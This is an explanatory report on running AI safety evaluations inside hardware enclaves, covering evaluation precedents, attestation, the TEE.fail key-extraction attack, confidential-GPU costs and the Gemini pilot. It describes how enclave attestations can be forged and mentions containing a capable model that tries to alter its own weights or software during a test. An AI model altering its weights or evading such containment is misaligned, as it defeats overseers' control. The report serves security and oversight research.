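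Developers in the Face Recognition Vendor Test learn what kind of images to expect but don't get samples. Asked whether samples are available, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) answer "In short, no" in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* and refer developers to the published standard for passport photographs. Truong and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI benchmarks.

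NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) covers the part of the programme that tests software for finding one face among many. NIST publishes all results under the developer's name and doesn't allow anonymous entries. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, so it can't withdraw later to hide a bad score. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, has given AI developers more freedom. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tested 27 private versions of its models there and then published the best.

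The encryption protects the software only on its way to NIST, which has to decrypt it to run it. After that, the developer relies on the agreement. NIST promises to protect the software with at least reasonable care, to use it only for the agreed test, and not to share it with third parties without written permission. NIST does not promise to delete the software, and the agreement lets it run the software again if someone finds an error in an earlier test.

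Many companies have accepted these terms. A December 2019 NIST report on differences between demographic groups covered nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, which is good evidence that firms will give working proprietary software to a public body they trust. But I would be surprised if a leading AI developer signed the same form.

 

Entrants agree not to bring any claim against the test's staff or sponsors, and preliminary data from the test may fall under federal disclosure rules. For a leading AI developer, giving up the right to sue over a leak would be a serious concession. Compiling the software wouldn't help much, because a thief who has the whole package can run it even if they can't read it.

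Under the agreement for NIST's test, submitted software has to be stable but doesn't have to be a commercial product or in use anywhere. A buyer who relies on the ranking therefore has to find out separately whether the vendor is selling the version that was tested.

### Hospitals let the model come to the data

Medical researchers have a different reason for secrecy. Hospitals often can't release patients' scans, whatever the model's owner promises, so the model has to be sent to the data. The DREAM challenges, a long-running series of open contests in biomedicine, call this approach "model to data".

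In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which began in 2016, teams tried to detect breast cancer from screening images that they couldn't download. They sent the organisers their software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers ran the containers on a protected cloud system and returned scores and limited logs. Teams could also train their models this way, without seeing the images. The organisers later tested the software on images from Sweden, which showed whether models that worked on American patients also worked elsewhere.

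The organisers could inspect the containers, but this mattered less than it would for a commercial model, because DREAM generally expects its best performers to publish their methods. The challenge shows that people can develop and test a model on data they never see, although debugging was slow and awkward. It does not show that the model can be kept secret from the organisers, which an escrow evaluation also requires.

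MedPerf, a testing platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies the same idea across many hospitals. Each hospital keeps its own data, runs the model on its own machines and sends back only the performance figures. The cancer institute Dana-Farber reports that a brain tumour challenge used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. For a follow-up study, MLCommons counted 51 participating institutions by August 2024.

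Ordinary MedPerf protects the patients' data well but the model poorly. If a model is tested at 32 sites, up to 32 organisations end up with a copy, and its owner has to trust all of them. For a developer reluctant to give its weights to a single evaluator, this would be worse than an escrow.

MLCommons has tried to fix this with enclaves. In an early prototype, the data's owner placed the dataset in an enclave with a digital contract setting out how others could use it. Anyone who wanted to test a model had to go through the contract. In August 2026, a version on Google's cloud extended the protection to the model. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that it tests medical models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Trask and colleagues describe the models as encrypted imaging models. The models ran in Confidential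 Space, the Google service that Trask and colleagues used for the DeepMind pilot.

Of these precedents, only the new MedPerf aims to keep both the model and the test data secret from everybody, including the organisation running the machines. Its technical design should transfer fairly directly to language models, but AI developers have less reason to cooperate. A company with a medical imaging model needs hospitals' data to show that its product works on new patients, whereas an AI developer can publish scores on plenty of other tests.

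### The host usually sets the terms

Kaggle, NIST and the hospitals offer things entrants want, such as prize money, a place in a respected ranking or access to patients' data. They can insist on a standard interface, a licence or publication by name, and turn away anyone who objects. With a leading AI model, the evaluator usually has to ask the developer to cooperate. ARC Prize couldn't make Anthropic change its retention rule, so it had to choose between exposing its questions and going without a score.

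The entries are also much smaller. The model that won the 2025 ARC competition takes up about 8 GB, compared with 2 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. A theft would have done the winners little harm, since they had to publish their solution anyway. Even if Kaggle has a good record with such entries, that is little evidence that it could protect a model that thieves would spend millions to obtain.

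An escrow could still copy several practices from these hosts. NIST's validation package would catch many faults before a developer deposited anything, and its rule on withdrawal would stop developers from hiding bad results. An escrow could also easily adopt DrivenData's practice of restricting logs more tightly as the data becomes more sensitive. The precedents help least with deletion. Kaggle, NIST and TIRA each have a good reason to keep what they receive, whether to catch cheats, correct mistakes or repeat an experiment. An escrow that deletes what it receives would have to give up those benefits or provide them another way.

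## Can sealed hardware take the place of a trusted intermediary?

Kaggle and NIST can read everything they run, so their entrants have to trust them. With an enclave, an intermediary would still own and run the machine, but its staff shouldn't be able to read what the machine is processing. Trask and colleagues avoid calling this "trustless". In their account, an enclave protects its contents unless the company running the machine and the chipmaker work together against the user. A flaw in the chip or the software can also expose the contents, and researchers demonstrated a serious flaw in October 2025.

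Intel's current enclave technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a complete computer with its own operating system that exists as software on a larger server. Earlier enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program, and Schnabl and colleagues note that the small memory of these enclaves made AI work difficult. The operator controls the host, which is the software that runs the server itself, outside the enclave.

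### How an enclave works

The operator of a rented computer could read the customer's data, or could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results.

To defend against both, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This works only if the secrets never leave the chip and the manufacturer protects the keys it uses to sign certificates.

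The chip creates a separate, temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory. An operator who copied the memory or removed the disk should therefore get only encrypted data.

To show which program is running, the machine measures its software as it starts, which means that it takes a hash of each layer. The firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, hashes the operating system before handing over control. The operating system does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the program that runs the test. Anyone who alters a layer changes its hash, and the layer below records that hash before the altered code has a chance to run. The chip then signs the measurements together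 with two other items:

attestation = sign( measurements, user's random number, enclave's public key )

Because the user has just chosen the random number, the operator cannot pass off an old attestation as a new one. The enclave generates the public key when it starts and keeps the matching private key inside. A user who encrypts data to that public key knows that only the enclave described in the attestation can decrypt the data.

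A user who has only a hash knows that the machine is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one. To find out, the user needs reproducible builds, which let anyone who compiles the published source code get a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same hash. The developer and the evaluator can each rebuild the software or rely on someone else who has. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

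Before releasing any data, each party checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that its own random number is present, and that every measurement matches the expected value, so neither has to take the other's word for any of this.

These checks establish what the software is, but somebody still has to judge whether it is safe. A program that sends its input to the operator would produce a valid attestation. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the measurements. Enclave software therefore has to leave out many ordinary features, including screen and keyboard support and most ways of sending data out.

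Nobody outside the chip companies can rebuild the lowest layers, because the companies keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues accept this, since users have to trust the chip's maker anyway. The maker also supplies the same code to everyone, which makes it hard for an operator to prepare a special version for one victim.

Real services also fall short of this higher up the stack. Google's Confidential Space, which hosted the DeepMind pilot, has an open-source operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce its builds because each takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about enclaves (trusted execution environments, or TEEs), adds that Google doesn't publish its firmware's source code. The host also supplies configuration tables containing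 code that the enclave's operating system runs, and Google publishes no signed values to check them against. The post's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on enclaves.

### Two users who don't trust each other

Chip makers designed enclaves for a customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider. That customer chooses the program and knows what it does. An escrow evaluation puts two customers' data in the same enclave. Memory encryption doesn't protect them from each other because the program can read both sides' data, so the program itself has to provide that protection.

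Trask and colleagues explain this with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. This is safe because the program is short enough to read and contains no secrets.

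In a model test, either side's code may contain trade secrets, so the pilot's software lets each side black out passages that call only approved functions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats protecting a user's data and protecting a model as separate problems that need separate designs. The user wants to confirm that the system doesn't save, copy or log their data. Without a way to audit the system, the user has to trust both the model's owner and the cloud provider. The model's owner wants to confirm that only software it has authorised receives the weights, and that nobody can reconstruct them by studying the running model. An evaluator who accepts hidden inference code is partly in the same position as a user who can't audit the system, and must again rely on the developer for anything the approved list of functions fails to catch.

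### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol applies these ideas to a complete audit, from compressing the model (if necessary) to serving the tested version to customers. Each stage runs in a new enclave with its own attestation.

The serving stage goes further than most proposals for sealed testing. Along with each answer x to a prompt p, the customer receives a signed record that ties them to the model and its test result R:

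sign( h(model), p, x, R )

A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good safety score could take this record to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something. Each customer's session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing remains from the previous session. Customers might still learn something about the weights by asking the model many carefully chosen questions, and the protocol doesn't prevent this.

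Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a summarisation test, MMLU and ToxicChat, which contains toxic prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They then repeated the tests without an enclave on ordinary processors (CPUs) and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models.

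| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| No enclave, one NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's introduction puts the cost at "2.2× the cost of CPU and 21.7× that of GPU inference". This sounds as if the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but 21.7 is the ratio between an ordinary CPU and a GPU. To compare the enclave with the GPU, the two figures have to be multiplied:

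5.80 / 0.12 = (5.80 / 2.61) × (2.61 / 0.12) ≈ 2.2 × 21.7 ≈ 48

At the speeds in the table, a test that produces 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU.

Very little of this gap comes from the enclave's protections. With the same number of cores, the enclave ran only about 10% slower than the ordinary machine. Its cost per token doubled mainly because Nitro reserves part of the computer for the host, so the researchers had to rent one twice the size. Most of the gap arose because they couldn't use a GPU with Nitro Enclaves.

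The prototype's test scores also vary by chance. The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU in the three CPU set-ups because it picks its words partly at random. Some of the 7.5-point gap between the enclave's score and the full-precision model's may therefore be due to chance rather than compression.

Nitro is an odd choice for removing trust in an operator, because Amazon both supplies the secure hardware and runs the data centre. An attack that would otherwise require two companies to collude would need only one. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust Amazon. They also say that full memory encryption protects the enclave from someone with physical access, but the Ritual author says in a post that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory at all. If so, the prototype lacked that protection.

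Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several companies, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would also make a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose both the model and the questions.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Schnabl and colleagues were too pessimistic when they expected that a version with GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times the ordinary running time. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU produces its own attestation and exchanges encrypted data with an enclave on the CPU. Rajore and colleagues had already tested this mode in 2024 with Llama2-7B on an H100. Each sample took 0.05354 seconds in confidential mode and 0.05298 seconds without it, a difference of about 1%.

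That percentage is an average of only ten short runs, so its exact value means little. A much smaller language model, BERT-Base, slowed down by about 18%, although the extra time per sample was less than half of Llama's. This suggests that much of the extra time is a fixed delay from communicating with the GPU, which matters less when the GPU has more work.

More thorough measurements on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs support this. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same server with confidential mode on and off. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) did similar tests for Phala, which runs a cloud service based on enclaves. Both companies would benefit from low overhead figures, but both papers also report high ones.

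| Workload on Blackwell GPUs | Speed lost in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four GPUs, patched software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight GPUs, patched software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU, range across different models and workloads | 1% to about 59% | Yin and Wang |

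The GPU's own calculations run at almost exactly the usual speed. Yin and Wang explain that the GPU protects its memory by blocking access to it, without encrypting each byte. The delays occur when the CPU and GPU communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one common program for running models, each step, which produces one token for every request in progress, needs about 185 commands:

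185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This is close to the 2.28 milliseconds per step that they measured. Sending the commands as a single bundle removes most of the delay.

The 35–39% losses with unpatched software have a different cause. Software for running models normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copying holds up other work and leaves the GPU idle. The patches move the copying to a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the main one). In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting closed 57% of the gap. Their access to the hardware was limited and most of their figures come from single runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the small differences.

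Confidential mode can slow an evaluation more than many other workloads, because many tests ask for short answers. With eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% loss of speed when answers were 256 tokens long and only 1.1% at 2,048 tokens, so a multiple-choice test will probably slow down more than one with long reasoning. But an evaluation runs once or a few times, so a loss that would ruin a commercial service can be tolerable. Even the 59% loss in the table would only multiply the computing bill by about 2.4. Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with ordinary software, but only 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

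*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds signed records of what happened inside the enclave during evaluation, as well as during training and ordinary use. It runs on Intel TDX and an H100, and slows common operations by less than 11%. This slowdown seems to be in addition to the enclave's own, because the researchers aimed to keep overhead low compared with confidential computing on the same machine.

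### Several GPUs at once

Leading models are too big for one GPU. With GPUs of the H100's generation, a customer who wanted to use several in confidential mode had to take every GPU in the server. Yin and Wang showed that a server can divide eight B300s, a type of Blackwell GPU, into confidential groups for different customers. Two GPUs in a group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and two customers using the server at once could each see only their own GPUs. A software fault prevented a full test with all eight B300s, but Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s.

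Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. A larger model would need several servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPUs and the network, so data going to another server has to pass through the CPU. Neither team measured how much this slows a model down. A coming standard called TDISP should restore the direct route, but the hardware and software that Asad and Grunseid used didn't support it yet.

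Using several GPUs also leaves a gap in the attestation. Switches connect the GPUs, and a program on the host called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs can exchange data. A customer can check the CPU's enclave, each GPU's attestation and whether its own connections appear healthy. The customer can't check which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or the switches' routing tables. The operator therefore still controls where a model's internal traffic goes. The GPUs encrypt this traffic, which should limit what an operator could learn by redirecting it. However, both papers measured performance, and neither tried to break the protection.

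### The TEE.fail attack

All of this depends on the chip's secrets staying in the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, LLC showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. The attack works on the type of memory in current servers. Two similar attacks published shortly before worked only on an older type, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

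On Intel machines, the team extracted a key that let them produce valid attestations for software that wasn't running in an enclave. The machines were fully up to date, and Intel's own system rated them as trusted. On AMD's newest server chips, the team extracted signing keys from a program running inside an enclave. Confidential GPUs rely on the CPU's enclave, so the team could get around NVIDIA's protection without breaking the GPU itself. They presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, then ran AI software with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

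Breaking into a server over the internet is not enough for this attack. The attacker needs both physical access to the machine and control of the kernel, the core of its operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The machine's owner can easily get both. Once everything is in place, the attack takes three minutes according to Schneier, or about 15 according to the Ritual author. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

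In an escrow evaluation, a dishonest owner of the machine could use such a key to forge an attestation with a genuine signature, the right random numbers and the measurements that the developer and the evaluator expected. Once they sent in the model and the questions, the owner could read both. The owner could also sign any score it liked. None of the checks described earlier would reveal the fraud.

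Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors, but repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The servers in both Blackwell studies used Xeon 6 chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. An update probably couldn't help much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't use one to change the memory-encryption hardware in existing chips, so they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

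The companies had set this limit before the failure. Intel had taken the same position on the two earlier attacks, and AMD's technical description of SEV-SNP already excluded physical attacks. AMD does fix some flaws that an operator could exploit without touching the hardware. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes one that could let a malicious host interfere with an enclave, and AMD released a remedy.

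But some software attacks are out of scope too. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research in which the host traced which parts of memory an Intel enclave was using, although it couldn't read the contents. AMD says its own enclaves were never meant to prevent this kind of observation, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. Chantasantitam and colleagues used mathematical software to check that nobody could forge PAL*M's records, but their assumptions also exclude physical attacks and treat memory tracing as a separate problem.

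### Who has custody of the machine?

An attestation shows what software a machine is running, but usually not where the machine is or who can open its case. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its enclaves, and the Ritual author says anyone could run it on a suitable computer at home and get an attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. Confidential Space solves this problem with an extra signature from Google, and Amazon and Microsoft also sign for the machines in their clouds.

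Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location, or accepting only chips known to be in safe places. Intel has designed a way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a given chip, but hadn't released the tools when the Ritual author wrote. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm in person that a provider holds the hardware. The Ritual author objects that someone has to check every chip, which would be impractical for a large network. An escrow would need only a few machines, so it could easily have each one checked.

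With these measures, both sides know who has the machine, but they still have to agree on who that should be. If the developer has it, whether in its own data centre or on its parent company's cloud, as in the DeepMind pilot, the evaluator's questions are at risk. If the evaluator has it, the weights are at risk. The safest choice is a well-guarded data centre that belongs to neither. According to the Ritual author, large cloud providers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and an attack like TEE.fail would probably need several people and leave traces.

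The author worries more that a government with authority over both the cloud provider and the chip maker might force them to cooperate, breaking the assumption that they won't collude. The risk depends on chip makers keeping copies of the secrets they put into their chips, which the author admits is speculation.

For the most dangerous models, even a neutral data centre may not satisfy the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. At the top two, meant for models whose theft would be very harmful, RAND strongly recommends enclaves when they are available and requires them to protect against physical attack. Intel and AMD say their enclaves don't protect against the kind of physical attack TEE.fail used, so the building and its guards would have to provide that protection.

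An enclave therefore leaves the intermediary with a smaller job. In an ordinary escrow, a dishonest employee could copy the model or the questions with a single command, and the owners might never know. With an enclave, the same employee would normally have to attach equipment to the server and tamper with its operating system, or find a new flaw. Locks, seals and cameras can protect against someone opening the server. Since most tests last hours or days, the developer and the evaluator could also each send someone to watch the machine throughout.

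## Has it been done with a real proprietary model?

In 2026, two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret, inside an enclave designed to hide their questions from Google. It appears to be the only test so far that put a leading AI company's own language model and an outsider's private questions in the same enclave. Much of the procedure came from a 2024 rehearsal in which neither side used anything secret.

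### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran the rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret tests. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the rehearsal as the first practical test they know of that used NVIDIA H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations.

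Each organisation set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for computing on data that its owner won't share. Each server held the "secret" material and a made-up version in the same format. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the organisations had to change their firewall rules before the three copies could communicate.

A researcher from either side could write the test against the made-up versions, then submit the code with rules for what it could read, what it could release and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed the code and approved the run, and the two servers sent their files to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Only the researcher who started the test received the result. The enclave then shut down and cleared whatever it still held.

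The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds (about 4%). People spent the rest of the time writing the test and agreeing to it. A real test could take longer, because these reviewers had only five questions, a public model and nothing at stake. The team also planned to judge the burden by how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, which is probably a better guide for a real test, but they published no figure for it.

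The rehearsal showed that two organisations could take a test from proposal to result through a GPU enclave without giving each other their files, but it did not address the harder problems. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which few commercial developers would accept. Both sides could also read all the code, so neither had to approve hidden code. The team warned that in larger systems, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal details of a model. Participants found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. OpenMined now says the rehearsal missed the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets.

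OpenMined also worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, on partly private material. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a search of more than 200,000 training documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, chosen as substitutes for dangerous ones. The evaluator wrote the search code using imitation data. EleutherAI held the real documents and reviewed the code before it ran. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and gave the evaluator only a summary.

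The search found 79% of the relevant documents on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, but only 57% of those on influenza. Of the documents it flagged for RSV, a respiratory virus, 11% were relevant. The team could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a company's secret data wouldn't know this, so the team recommends measuring a method's accuracy elsewhere first.

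The evaluator also had no strong proof that the approved code had run on the promised data, which OpenMined lists as future work. An enclave's attestation could help prove which code ran, and a cryptographic commitment could help prove that it used the promised data.

### The Gemini pilot

The pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 involved real secrets on both sides. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026. MINT Research reports that it took no payment for the work.

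AVERI used prompts that MLCommons holds in reserve for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. No model had processed these prompts before the pilot. AVERI used them to test whether Gemini would give harmful answers on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote the prompts had signed strict non-disclosure terms. Even the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards, which include AVERI staff, generally didn't see the prompts.

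Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives much less detail about this second test.

The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel's TDX and a single NVIDIA H100. Google's model-serving program ran inside the virtual machine and exchanged data with the other software through a channel that works only within one machine. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model could have had at most about 40 billion parameters if each took two bytes and the GPU held them all. Naming the hardware therefore revealed something about the model's size, which developers may keep secret.

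Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft inside.
3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
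5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, marking any passages that the other side mustn't read.
6. Each reads the visible part of the other's code, receives a signed statement about the hidden part, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Both sides upload their secrets before they approve each other's code. This is safe only if PySyft reliably blocks all runs until both have approved, so the attestation has to cover PySyft as well as the operating system. The parties shut the enclave down after the run. Trask and colleagues don't describe a separate proof of deletion, so the two sides seem to have relied on the enclave losing its encryption keys when it stopped.

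In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate scores, but AVERI also needed the model's answers because its own staff graded them. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and it alone decrypted the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, so it couldn't check grades it thought were wrong or study the exact wording that caused a failure.

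The public learned even less. Nobody published a safety score for the model, and Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts AVERI used, so outsiders can't judge how Gemini did or whether the sample was large enough to be informative. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model in the enclave behaved like the one Google sells, because Trask and colleagues don't report comparing the two.

### How to approve code that you can't read

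AVERI had to approve inference code that Google wanted to keep partly hidden. The pilot's software was meant to make this safe by letting the hidden code call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

Trask and colleagues' method relies on large programs being made up of small operations. How Google arranges Gemini's layers may be a trade secret, but adding two arrays of numbers isn't. Developers often write models with open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. A proprietary model written entirely this way is a long, secret series of calls to public functions.

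A tool called syft-restrict checks each hidden passage against the list. If no function in a passage can send data out, or write it somewhere that would send it out, the passage as a whole can't either.

Suppose a hidden passage multiplies its input by one array, adds another, and repeats this forty times with variations that took the developer years to find. The evaluator would learn that the passage contains only approved calculations, but not which ones or in what order.

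The method depends on the list being right, and somebody has to judge the many functions in a large library. It also protects the questions better than the weights. Google received no output from the enclave, so a calculation hidden in its inference code had no obvious way to send the questions back. An evaluator does receive the output, so if its code can reach the weights, a hidden calculation could use ordinary arithmetic to copy some of them into the result. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak the developer's intellectual property, but whether copying a number is a leak depends on the number. Limiting the size of the output would probably help more, since a few kilobytes of scores can't hold many gigabytes of weights.

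The check also doesn't show that the hidden code does the right calculation. The code could make the model refuse more requests than the commercial version does and still pass, because refusing doesn't require a network connection.

Human approval is a weak safeguard without technical limits on what the code can do. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a flaw in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier, which ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or properly isolating it from the server. The pilot used a later version, 0.10.

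### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Google couldn't apply this method to all of its code because it had kept some proprietary functions instead of rebuilding them from open-source parts. As a result, AVERI couldn't read all the code or rely on the list to cover the rest. This method is the best answer so far to the hardest design problem, but it has not yet covered a whole commercial model.

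The operating system had a similar gap. Outsiders have validated Google's process for building it but can't reproduce the builds. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't confirm for itself that this version matched the source code.

Google owned the model and ran the cloud that hosted the test, and its services also signed and verified the machine's attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its user from a dishonest cloud provider, and here the cloud provider was the company that AVERI was hiding its questions from. The rehearsal was better in this respect because its host, Microsoft, owned neither the model nor the questions.

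| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 AVERI test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts (private) |
| Code | Both sides could read everything | Some proprietary code escaped both inspection and the list |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Enclave hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 |
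| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Who received the result | The researcher who started the test | AVERI, which then reported to Google |

Trask and colleagues also write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. The TEE.fail attack had cast serious doubt on that claim ten months before the announcement, and Google has physical access to its own servers.

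Nothing suggests that Google tried to see the test prompts. It would have had to tamper with its own data centre, or hide something in its code while several partners were examining the project, and would have gained only a set of safety prompts. An accident is more likely, such as prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. The pilot was a real improvement on testing through the API in protecting against such accidents. But Isaac and colleagues claim more than AVERI could verify when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

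Google took a smaller risk than AVERI did, because the weights stayed on Google's own cloud and weren't those of its best model. Trask and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier class", but Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. The pilot is good evidence that a developer will seal an older, cheaper model on its own cloud, but it offers little evidence about whether one would send its best model to an independent host.

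Almost everything known about the pilot comes from the organisations that took part. The technical report has 30 authors, all from these organisations, and half of them list Google as an affiliation.

### People cost more than computing

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA's 2023 tests of the H100. They don't report measuring the slowdown in the pilot, but it hardly matters for a test that fits on one GPU. The slow part was getting the lawyers to agree and the engineers to review one another's code, though Trask and colleagues don't say how many hours either took.

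Some of this work should take less effort the second time. Two evaluators tested the same model, one after the other, and the second could presumably reuse much of the first one's work, but Trask and colleagues don't say whether it did. Their long-term aim is a standard process that needs almost no human effort, which they compare to the browser padlock that participants asked for in 2024. That seems a long way off while somebody has to examine each developer's private code.

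Isaac and colleagues expect sealed tests to matter most for highly sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity, and for tests by government bodies. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help contain a very capable model during such a test. They suggest that if the model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. Attestation as they describe it wouldn't ensure this, because the machine measures its software only as it loads. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the test to catch later changes.

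### Has another developer followed?

As of early December 2026, no other developer seems to have announced a double-blind test of its own model. The most relevant work elsewhere addresses separate parts of the problem.

In June 2026, the think tank Pour Demain tested a much larger model, GLM-5.1, and looked deeper inside it. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the test had no secret weights to protect. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI institute that copies a model's internal activity as each layer runs. Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33% with the tool attached and by about 7% in ordinary use.

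McCann-Sayles and Verma trace most of this to the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Bundling the commands normally avoids most of the delay, but the tool can't copy anything while the GPU works through a bundle, so it turns bundling off. In one comparison, turning bundling off alone produced a 33.1% slowdown in confidential mode, and attaching the tool raised this only to 38.3%. Even without an enclave, turning bundling off increased the running time in the same comparison from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep bundling for the layers that an evaluator isn't studying.

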